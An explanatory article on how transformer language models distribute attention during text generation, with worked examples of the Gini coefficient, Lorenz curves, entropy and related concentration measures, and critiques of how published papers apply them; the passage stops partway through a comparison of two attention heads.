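# Measuring where language models attend during generation: the Gini coefficient and other attention statistics

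## How a language model spreads attention while it writes

Attention statistics summarise how a large language model distributes weight over a text while it writes the next part. Most such models are transformers, neural networks that compute, for each new piece of text, a weight for every earlier piece. An answer of a few hundred words can involve hundreds of millions of these attention weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, condense the weights into single figures such as the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income data. They use these figures to try to tell whether a model is drawing on the user's question or on its own earlier sentences.

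### The prompt and the text that follows it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model starts from a text called the prompt. The tokens in the prompt are called prompt tokens, and the tokens the model writes after them are called generated tokens.

A language model writes in two phases, which Hugging Face's course chapter *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The model can pick the most probable token, as in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), or draw one at random in a way that favours probable tokens.

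Each token the model writes joins the input for the next one. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the first generated token depends on those 100, and the fifty-first depends on 150, a third of which the model wrote. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes this as "a context increasingly produced by the model itself".

Errors also behave differently in prefill and decode. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) examines the small distortions caused by pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes fewer resources to run. Distortions in the prompt's internal representation stay fixed once prefill ends. A distortion during decode can change which token the model picks, and every later step then attends over a different history, so the damage can grow. Errors don't build up this way in tasks where the model only processes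 a prompt.

### One attention head, step by step

Each token has a vector, a list of numbers called its hidden state, which the model updates through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation.

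A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far to determine how much weight each token gets. The value vector is the content a token passes on when it gets weight.

For the token at position $i$, the head computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

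Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and $y_i$ is the head's output. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It also exaggerates differences, so a score that is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. A head's weights at one step form its attention distribution.

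Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing as the query and key vectors get longer. If the entries of both vectors behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the vectors has variance $d_k$, the number of entries in each. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish.

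An invented example with three tokens shows the whole calculation. The prompt is "Cats chase", and the model has just written "mice". It now processes "mice" to choose a fourth token. The key vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query vector for "mice" is (1, 1, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
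| Cats (prompt) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| chase (prompt) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| mice (generated) | (1, −1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (4, 4) | (0.36, 0.36) |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The last column uses unrounded weights, and its sum is the head's output, (1.03, 0.85). Without the division by 2, "Cats" would have received 0.87 of the weight, so the scaling also affects how concentrated the distribution is.

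Every token has its own query, and stacking the resulting distributions gives the attention matrix. If the query of "chase" is (0, 2, 0, 0), the matrix for this head is:

| Token being processed | weight on Cats | weight on chase | weight on mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| chase | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| mice | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Each row is one attention distribution and sums to 1. The columns have no fixed sum. The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. A row therefore covers only the tokens up to and including its own. In what follows, "earlier" tokens include the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row always has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

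The weights used to choose the fourth token are in the third row of the matrix, because the fourth token doesn't exist yet and has no query. This makes it easy to be off by one when reading the matrix. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives the general rule that, with $N$ prompt tokens, the step that produces the $k$-th generated token takes its query from the token just before it and spreads weight over $N + k - 1$ tokens. Each step adds only that one row. Serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the newest token.

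### From one head to thousands

The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads in each layer and six layers in the half that wrote the output. Current models have many more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of three open models from Meta:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Attention distributions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
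| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 |

These models also have eight "key/value heads" per layer, each shared by several query heads to save memory. Each query head still has its own attention distribution, so the number of query heads is the right count here.

A 500-token answer from the smallest of the three involves 512,000 distributions, each over hundreds or thousands of tokens, which is too many to inspect by eye. A claim such as "the model's attention moved away from the prompt" depends on which layers and heads a researcher includes and how they are averaged, so two researchers who choose differently can get different results from the same text.

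The heads of a layer work in parallel. The layer projects each head's output back to the size of the hidden state, adds up the results, and adds that sum to the token's existing hidden state (details in Cunningham and Muça Cirone, *Contribution Weights*, 2026). From the second layer upward, the hidden state of "mice" already contains something of "Cats" and "chase", and so does the value vector that a head computes from it. When a later token puts weight on "mice", part of what it receives may therefore have come indirectly from the prompt. A model can thus use the prompt heavily while putting little direct weight on it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), even after old tokens have dropped out of the stretch of text a model can process, the hidden states of the remaining tokens implicitly represent information from them.

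Some layers in recent models don't produce weights like these. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives. In sparse attention, each query attends to only a subset of the earlier tokens, and most versions apply the usual softmax to that subset. Linear attention and state-space layers compress the earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. The model can no longer retrieve individual tokens from that summary, so these layers have no softmax distribution over tokens to measure.

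Many designs mix these types. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines a small model with full softmax attention in 6 of its 24 layers and linear attention in the other 18. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes one conversion of a model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family that keeps full attention in 9 of 36 layers. An attention statistic for the converted model therefore describes only a quarter of its layers. With 32 heads per layer, the model produces 288 attention distributions per step instead of 1,152. Still, Tan and colleagues found that the high-performing open models they compared continue to retrieve individual tokens directly.

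### The question behind the numbers

People usually want to know whether a model is still using the prompt or has begun to follow its own text. The prompt has a fixed number of tokens while the generated text keeps growing, so the prompt is a shrinking part of what the model can attend to. *BOS Summary* (2026) opens with this point in its proposal for models that process images and text. A model that stops using the prompt might ignore an instruction or describe something that isn't in the picture.

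Where a head's attention weight goes is a separate matter from how unevenly the head spreads it. In the example above, the two prompt tokens together receive 0.91 of the weight. If the weights of "Cats" and "mice" were swapped, the prompt's share would fall to 0.33, but the distribution would be exactly as uneven as before, with 0.67 on one token. The Gini coefficient measures unevenness, so the swap would not change it. A high value means that a few tokens have most of the weight, whether or not they belong to the prompt.

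A token's attention weight is also an imperfect measure of how much the token affects the output. In the example, "mice" gets a weight of only 0.09, but its value vector is so long that it moves the head's output slightly further than "chase" does with 0.24 (a distance of 0.51 against 0.49). Conversely, the first token of the text is an attention sink in many models, receiving a large weight while carrying little relevant content. Other heads, feed-forward networks and further layers also come between one head's output and the word the model finally produces.

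The tokens with the largest attention weights are not necessarily the crucial ones in a given case, though everyday descriptions of attention can hide this. Hugging Face's course fairly describes what attention makes possible, calling it the "ability to focus on relevant information" and giving the example that "France" and "capital" are the crucial words for completing "The capital of France is". Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention would make models easier to interpret, and reported that many heads seemed to track the grammar and meaning of sentences. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that analysts often implicitly treat a large weight as evidence of importance. Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output.

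### Getting hold of the weights

Attention weights don't appear in a model's output text, so a researcher needs a copy of the model to read them. In practice, this means using an "open-weight" model. (Here "weight" refers to the parameters learned in training, not to attention weights.) Companies that offer a model only through an app or a programming interface normally return just text, so outside researchers measure attention on open families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

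The researcher also needs software that returns the attention matrix, and fast software generally doesn't keep it. Standard attention writes the full matrix to the graphics processor's main memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by processing the keys in blocks, keeping a running maximum and a running sum of the exponentials, and rescaling the partial output as it goes. The output is exact, but the program never stores the full matrix. For GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

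In Hugging Face's Transformers library, setting `output_attentions=True` makes the model return its attention weights. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns one array per layer, containing a matrix of post-softmax weights for each head. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* specifies that during generation it returns a separate set of arrays for each generated token. The library's usual default, a fast routine called SDPA, does not support this setting. According to Hugging Face's *GPU* guide, the library issues a warning and falls back to a slower implementation called "eager". Researchers can also select it themselves by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that all the implementations perform the same computation. Eager is therefore slower and uses more memory but gives the same results, apart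 from rounding.

Storing the full attention matrices for a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 205 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 matrices with 100 million entries each, at two bytes per entry. To study only generation, it is enough to keep the new row of each matrix at each step, which takes about 20 megabytes per step at that length.

On servers that handle many users, the obstacle to measuring attention is speed. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) report in *OrigaMI* that two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, use FlashAttention-style routines by default. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token inputs, recomputing the attention weights separately reduced throughput by 19.9%. A modified routine that exports the weights as it runs reduced throughput by 5.2%, but it keeps only weights above a chosen threshold. Those are enough to find the few tokens with the most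 weight, but a Gini coefficient for the whole distribution also requires the small weights.

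## The Gini coefficient of an attention distribution

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of wealth. In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz proposed a curve to show how unequally a population holds its wealth, and from 1912 the Italian statistician Corrado Gini developed a single number to measure the same inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large population owns everything. For national incomes, estimates run from about 0.24 in the most equal countries to above 0.6 in South Africa.

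The Gini coefficient of an attention distribution is calculated the same way, with tokens in place of people and attention weight in place of money. It measures concentration, or how unevenly a head spreads its weight across tokens.

### From the Lorenz curve to a number

A Lorenz curve for attention plots the running total of the tokens' weights, added in order from the least to the most attended token. Suppose a head gives five tokens the weights 0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05.

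| Fraction of tokens, least attended first | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their total attention weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If every token had a weight of 0.20, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Here it stays far below the diagonal and rises steeply at the end, because four of the five tokens together have only 0.30 of the weight. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the curve is 0.234, so the coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.234) = 0.532.

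In practice researchers skip the drawing and use a formula. One version compares every token with every other. For $n$ weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_i - w_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} .$$

The weights of an attention distribution sum to 1, so the denominator is $2n$. In the example, the top token differs from the other four by 0.60, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.65. The six differences among those four add to 0.16, which brings the total to 2.66. The double sum counts each pair twice, so $G$ = 5.32 / 10 = 0.532.

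The other common version sorts the weights from smallest to largest, $w_{(1)} \le \dots \le w_{(n)}$, and multiplies each by its rank:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\, w_{(k)}}{n\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_{(k)}} - \frac{n+1}{n} .$$

For the example, the sum of rank times weight is 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.24 + 0.40 + 3.50 = 4.33, and 2 × 4.33 / 5 − 6/5 is again 0.532.

The two formulas agree for any weights. The weight with rank $k$ is the larger member of $k-1$ pairs and the smaller member of $n-k$ pairs. In the sum of the differences, it is therefore added $k-1$ times and subtracted $n-k$ times, which gives it a net coefficient of $2k-n-1$. Summing $(2k-n-1)\,w_{(k)}$ over all ranks and dividing by $n$ gives the sorted formula when the weights sum to 1. The sorted formula is much faster on long texts, since 10,000 tokens form about 50 million pairs.

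The coefficient cannot reach 1. Its maximum, when one token has all the weight, is $G = 1 - 1/n$, which is 0.8 for five tokens and 0.999 for a thousand. Some researchers divide by this maximum, which changes the example's coefficient from 0.532 to 0.532 / 0.8 = 0.665.

The sorted formula also shows how much the coefficient changes when weight moves between tokens. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) points out that the coefficient is a piecewise linear function of the weights when they sum to 1. As long as the ranking stays the same, moving an amount $\delta$ of weight to a token $r$ ranks lower reduces $G$ by $2\delta r/n$. The effect depends on how many ranks the weight crosses, not on how large the two weights are. In the five-token example, moving 0.01 from the first token to the second reduces $G$ by 0.004, while moving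 it from the first to the last reduces $G$ by 0.016.

### Six criteria, translated into attention

The usual justification for choosing the Gini coefficient over other measures of unevenness comes from signal processing, where engineers call a list of numbers sparse if a few of them make up most of the total. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality.

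The table applies each criterion to the five weights above, whose coefficient is 0.532. Some of the changed lists no longer sum to 1, as a real attention distribution must, but rescaling them wouldn't affect the coefficient.

| Criterion | What changes in the attention weights | Required effect | Example | New Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Weight moves from a token with more to one with less, without reversing their order | Falls | Move 0.10 from the top token to the bottom one | 0.452 |
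| Scaling | All weights grow or shrink by the same factor | None | Halve every weight | 0.532 |
| Rising Tide | Every token gets the same extra amount | Falls | Add 0.10 to each weight | 0.355 |
| Cloning | A second set of tokens appears with the same weights | None | Ten tokens, each of the five weights twice | 0.532 |
| Bill Gates | One token, once far enough ahead, gets still more | Rises | Raise the top weight from 0.70 to 1.70 | 0.666 |
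| Babies | A token appears that gets no weight | Rises | Add a sixth token with weight 0 | 0.610 |

For attention, the Rising Tide criterion applies to the weights after the softmax. Adding a constant to every weight and rescaling mixes the head's distribution with a uniform one. Adding a constant to every score before the softmax leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

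Of the measures Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The runner-up, the Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the weights with the square root of the sum of their squares, failed only Cloning. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* that a measure not on that list, which they call the PQ Index, also meets all six.

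### Which criteria to want

The list is less demanding than it looks, because some criteria follow from others. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling also has Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning brings in Babies as well. Rising Tide follows from the first two too. Adding a constant and rescaling moves every weight the same fraction of the way towards the average, and a series of Robin Hood transfers can do the same. (Hurley and Rickard's table has one measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling but fails Rising Tide, the ratio of the root of the summed squares to the sum. That looks like a slip: on their own test case, going from 1, 3, 5 to 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, the ratio falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as it should. The ratio fails Cloning in any case, so their main result stands.)

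That leaves three criteria to decide on. The Robin Hood criterion is hard to give up, because it would be odd to call something a measure of concentration if it didn't fall when weight moved from the top token to one with less weight.

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, which matters when a researcher computes it over only some of the tokens. For example, the weights on the prompt tokens might sum to 0.9 at one step and to 0.09 much later, but if their proportions stay the same, so does the Gini coefficient within the prompt. The coefficient is therefore useful for studying which parts of the prompt stand out, but it doesn't show whether the model still attends to the prompt at all.

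Cloning is the most debatable of the three for attention. Under Cloning, a head that gives 0.70 to one token out of five is as concentrated as a head that gives 0.35 to each of two tokens out of ten, provided the remaining weights are split the same way. That is reasonable for measuring what fraction of the available text a head uses, but wrong for measuring how many tokens it uses, because that number has doubled. Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning by arguing that a measure should converge as more numbers are drawn from the same distribution, but they concede that it is arguable for some applications. They also note that when the number of entries is fixed, the Hoyer measure meets every criterion the Gini coefficient meets.

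The number of tokens grows during generation, so the disputed criterion affects every comparison between an early step and a late one. The Babies criterion raises a similar doubt. If a head keeps attending to the same three tokens in the same proportions while the model writes 500 more tokens that the head ignores, the Gini coefficient rises even though the head's attention to those three tokens hasn't changed. Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies, so anyone who rejects Babies but keeps Robin Hood and Scaling must also reject Cloning.

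Dividing the coefficient by its ceiling partly solves this problem. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) does this to make distributions over different numbers of tokens comparable. A value of 1 then always means that one token receives all the attention. But the divided coefficient no longer satisfies Cloning. The five-token example scores 0.665, while its ten-token clone scores 0.532 / 0.9 = 0.591. Researchers therefore can't cite Hurley and Rickard's result to justify the divided version.

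### The same number for different tokens

Besides the six criteria, Hurley and Rickard require that the order of the entries not affect the result, a more basic condition that all fifteen measures meet. This is harmless when measuring sparsity, but it is the Gini coefficient's main limitation for attention, because a weight's position in the list identifies its token.

Reordering the weights changes where attention goes but not the Gini coefficient, as with the swap in the "Cats chase mice" example. The five weights can be assigned to five tokens in 120 ways, and the coefficient is 0.532 for all of them. If the first three tokens belong to the prompt, the prompt's attention share is 0.88 when the weights are in the order 0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, and 0.20 when the order is reversed.

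Distributions with different shapes can also have the same Gini coefficient. If two tokens have 0.466 each and the other three share the rest equally, the coefficient is again 0.532. This head splits most of its attention between two tokens, while the earlier one clearly gives the most to a single token. The Gini coefficient therefore measures how concentrated attention is, but not which tokens receive it.

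### From one distribution to a whole model

The formulas apply to one list of weights. Researchers combine a model's many distributions in different ways, which makes published values hard to compare.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* computes the Gini coefficient of each row of a head's attention matrix, divides it by the highest value possible for that row, and averages over rows and heads. It leaves out the first row, which has only one token and a maximum of 0. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) work with image models and treat all the entries of a head's matrix as one list. They preferred the coefficient to entropy because it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to combine with other scores. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses single lists,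 one for text and one for images. *LoopVL* (2026) averages attention over many queries, then computes one coefficient per head.

The attention matrix for "Cats chase mice" in the previous section shows how much this matters. Its rows are (1), (0.73, 0.27) and (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), with zeros where the causal mask applies.

| Procedure | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Compute it for the second and third rows, then average | 0.31 |
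| The same, after dividing each by its ceiling | 0.52 |
| Put all nine entries in one list, including the three zeros from the mask | 0.57 |
| Put the six other entries in one list | 0.36 |
| Average the three rows first, then compute it once | 0.51 |

The zeros from the mask alone raise the Gini coefficient from 0.36 to 0.57. Image models like those Buratti and colleagues study have no such mask, so using their procedure on a language model requires deciding how to handle those zeros.

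Averaging attention rows before computing the coefficient can also erase concentration completely. If five queries each put all their weight on a different one of five tokens, every row has a coefficient of 0.8, the highest possible for five tokens. The average of the rows is uniform, so its coefficient is 0.

### Concentrated attention in code models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, measured attention because they wanted to shrink the key-value cache of code-generating models, which is easier if most cache entries get almost no attention. They examined four models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters, all from 2023 or earlier, on three sets of programming problems. They recorded the Gini coefficient and the sum of the two largest attention weights.

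In most layers the coefficient was above 0.9, and the two largest weights typically made up about 80% of the total. The first layer was the exception, with attention spread fairly evenly. The largest model, CodeLlama-7B, had the most concentrated attention.

A Gini coefficient above 0.9 is less extreme for attention over a long text than for national incomes. If $k$ out of $n$ tokens share all the weight equally, the coefficient is $1 - k/n$. With a thousand tokens, that is 0.999 for one token, 0.99 for ten and 0.9 for a hundred. A value just above 0.9 could therefore come from a head that spreads its weight evenly over nearly a hundred of the thousand tokens.

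The sum of the two largest weights rules that out, and combining it with the Gini coefficient also shows how unevenly the remaining weight is spread. Suppose two of a thousand tokens have 0.40 each and the other 998 share the remaining 0.20 equally. The coefficient is then 0.798. In a layer where the coefficient exceeds 0.9, the remaining 0.20 must be spread unevenly too. If some of the 998 tokens shared it equally, more than half of the 998 would have to get nothing.

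Neither figure shows which tokens are involved, so Zhang and colleagues also counted which token received the most attention, excluding the sink tokens at the start of the text. In CodeLlama-7B, the top token was a line break 78.2% of the time. In CodeGen-2B the figure was 90.8%, but in the two smaller models it was only 32.4% and 24.8%. (Their text once describes the 78.2% as a share of attention, but they define the figures in their table as how often a line break received the most attention.) They mention excluding sink tokens only for this count, so sinks probably account for part of the 80% on two positions.

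A line break has almost no meaning of its own, but Zhang and colleagues propose that early layers gather the content of each line of code into the hidden state of its line break, and later layers read it from there. The heavily attended positions would then carry information from many other tokens, so the paper doesn't conclude that the model needs only a few tokens. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a large attention weight on a line break doesn't show what its value vector contains.

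A second experiment supports the warning more directly. Zhang and colleagues hid the word "needle" in a list of 64 to 512 random numbers and asked a model to complete a line of code stating whether the word was there. They compared the full cache with two existing methods that keep only part of it. One keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, and the other also keeps tokens that have drawn a lot of attention. Both methods did well on short lists, but on longer ones their accuracy fell towards zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing between true and false, because the model could no longer process the instruction properly.

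Zhang and colleagues' own method, AnchorCoder, adds special tokens to the code and trains the model to collect information in them. With about 30% of the cache, the tuned model achieved between 97% and 110% of its original performance on the three problem sets. So the concentration of attention helped save memory, but only after further training had taught the model to store information in the positions that stayed in the cache.

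### What a difference of 0.003 can bear

*Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* (Fu, 2025) draws conclusions from a very small difference in the Gini coefficient. Fu trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on reasoning questions in order of difficulty, and a baseline model of the same size on all the questions together. On 1,000 validation prompts, the average Gini coefficient was 0.863 for the baseline and 0.860 for the curriculum model. Entropy and the average distance to the attended tokens were also higher in the curriculum model. Fu reads these differences together as a sign that the curriculum model is "looking around" more before it makes a prediction.

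Very different amounts of attention can produce such a change. Fu's questions and answers together average about 29 tokens. At that length, and as long as the ranking stays the same, the coefficient falls by 0.003 if 0.0016 of the weight moves from the most attended token to the least attended one, or if 0.044 moves from the most attended token to the second most attended. The first shift is negligible. The second might matter, but nobody would describe a small gain for the second most attended token as attention spreading widely.

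Fu reports that over 95% of heads changed in the same direction, and a permutation test across heads gave a p-value below 0.0001. The difference is therefore unlikely to be measurement noise, but this doesn't show that the curriculum caused it. All the heads come from the same two trained models, and two models trained in the same way from different random starting points might also differ by 0.003. Ruling this out would take several training runs of each kind, with each run rather than each head counted as one data point.

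The breakdown by layer raises further doubts.

| Layers | Baseline | Curriculum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.817 | 0.808 | −0.0083 |
| 4–11 | 0.882 | 0.882 | −0.0001 |
| 12–23 | 0.891 | 0.890 | −0.0013 |

By far the largest change is in the first four layers, but Fu places it in the deepest layers and links it to reasoning components there. The overall values of 0.863 and 0.860 match a plain average of the three rows, even though the rows cover 4, 8 and 12 layers. Weighting each row by its number of layers gives 0.876 and 0.874, so about a third of the difference between the overall values comes from using a plain average. Fu also describes a network with 12 layers of 12 heads but reports statistics for 24 layers and 288 heads.

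The curriculum model, whose attention was more even, had a smaller share of correct final answers than the baseline (0.21 versus 0.32), although its share of reasoning steps that matched the reference solution was higher (0.90 versus 0.88). The Gini coefficient doesn't show whether the curriculum model spread its attention to useful or irrelevant tokens.

With differences this small, the direction can depend on the choice of measure. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, an economics textbook, compares two lists of six incomes with the same average. Their Gini coefficients are 0.282 and 0.280, so the first list is slightly more unequal by that measure. Atkinson's measure, in a version that is more sensitive to the lowest incomes, reverses the order, with values of 0.127 and 0.132. Such reversals can happen only when the two Lorenz curves cross. If one curve lies closer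 to the diagonal along its whole length, the two lists are ranked the same way by every measure that meets a few basic conditions, including versions of Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. In Fu's data, entropy and the Gini coefficient differ in the same direction. For individual heads, plotting the two Lorenz curves would show whether that agreement depends on the measures chosen.

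## Entropy and other measures of concentration

Attention entropy measures roughly how many tokens a head uses, whereas the Gini coefficient is closer to measuring what fraction of the available tokens it uses. The formula comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. For $n$ attention weights that sum to 1,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln w_i ,$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all tokens have the same weight, so low entropy means high concentration.

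The five weights from the previous section (0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05) have an entropy of 0.250 + 0.230 + 0.202 + 0.186 + 0.150 = 1.018 nats. The top token has 70% of the weight but contributes a quarter of the entropy. The rest comes from the four small weights, so a long tail of tokens with little weight can raise entropy a lot.

### From nats to tokens

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It is the effective number of tokens, the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally. For the five weights, it is 2.77.

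Entropy meets four of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria and fails Cloning and Babies. Cloning the five tokens doubles the effective number to 5.53, and adding a token with no weight leaves it at 2.77. Those two criteria are the doubtful ones for a growing text, so failing them can be an advantage. Unlike the Gini coefficient, entropy stays the same when the model writes more tokens that the head ignores. (Hurley and Rickard list two Shannon measures that fail all six criteria, but neither is attention entropy. One uses squared values, the other uses values that need not sum to 1, and neither has its sign flipped so that higher means more concentrated.)

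Many researchers divide entropy by its maximum, $\ln n$, to get a value between 0 and 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tabular data, does this because each head has 4 positions to attend to in one dataset and 35 in the other, so the maximum entropies are 1.39 and 3.56 nats. In the five-token example, the normalized entropy is 1.018 / 1.609 = 0.63.

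The divided version doesn't measure a fraction of the tokens, though. Cloning the five tokens raises it from 0.63 to 0.74, although the head still attends to the same proportion of the tokens. Dividing the effective number by $n$ does give a fraction, which is 0.55 both before and after cloning. One minus this fraction meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, and therefore all six criteria, as the Gini coefficient does.

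### Measures that depend mostly on the top

Rényi entropy generalises Shannon's formula with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{\alpha} .$$

The higher the order $\alpha$, the more the result depends on the largest weights. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) lists the special cases. The formula becomes Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and $-\ln$ of the largest weight as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At order 0, it is the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero weight, which is useless for ordinary attention because the softmax gives every token some weight.

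Rényi entropy of order 2, $-\ln \sum w_i^2$, is the usual alternative to Shannon entropy. Its effective number of tokens is $1/\sum w_i^2$. In the example, the squared weights sum to 0.514, of which the top token contributes 0.49, so the effective number is 1.95.

A related quantity, $1 - \sum w_i^2$, is called the Gini–Simpson index or Gini impurity. Despite these names, it is not the Gini coefficient, and it falls as concentration rises.

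The two simplest measures are the largest weight (0.70 in the example) and the top-$k$ share, the sum of the $k$ largest weights (0.80 for $k = 2$). The top-$k$ share can also be read from the Lorenz curve, where the three least attended tokens have 0.20 of the weight, so the top two have 0.80.

Moving 0.01 of the weight between tokens in the example shows which part of the distribution affects each measure most.

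| 0.01 of weight moves from | Gini coefficient | Shannon entropy | Order-2 entropy | Largest weight | Top-2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first to second token | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.023 | −0.01 | 0 |
| first to fifth token | −0.016 | +0.025 | +0.025 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| fourth to fifth token | −0.004 | +0.002 | +0.0004 | 0 | 0 |

When attention shifts from one weight to another, the change in the Gini coefficient depends only on how far apart the two weights are in rank, so a shift between the two smallest weights counts as much as one between the two largest. The change in Shannon entropy depends on the ratio of the two weights, and the shift at the bottom has about a tenth of the effect of the shift at the top. The change in order-2 entropy depends on the difference between the weights, and the shift at the bottom has about a sixtieth of the effect of the shift at the top.

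A single very large weight can dominate an entropy value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average entropy of 1.21 nats for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rises to 2.61 nats when they leave out the first token. These values correspond to effective numbers of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens. If all heads were alike, a first token with about 75% of the weight would account for the whole difference.

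### When the measures disagree

In this example, two heads can each attend to 100 tokens. Head A spreads its weight evenly over 30 of them and gives the other 70 no weight. Head B puts 0.6 on one token and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 99.

| Measure | Head A | Head B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.59 | A |
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 3.40 | 2.51 | B |
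| Effective number of tokens | 30 | 12.3 | B |
| Order-2 entropy (nats) | 3.40 | 1.02 | B |
| Largest weight | 0.03 | 0.60 | B |
| Top-10 share | 0.33 | 0.64 | B |
| Top-30 share | 1.00 | 0.72 | A |

A is more concentrated by the Gini coefficient, because 70 of its tokens get no attention, but B is more concentrated by entropy, because one token dominates. Hurley and Rickard's six criteria can't decide between the two rankings, because one minus the effective fraction of tokens meets all six, as the Gini coefficient does, yet is higher for B (0.88) than for A (0.70).

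The Lorenz curves show where the disagreement comes from.

| Fraction of tokens, least attended first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A's total weight | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Head B's total weight | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1 |

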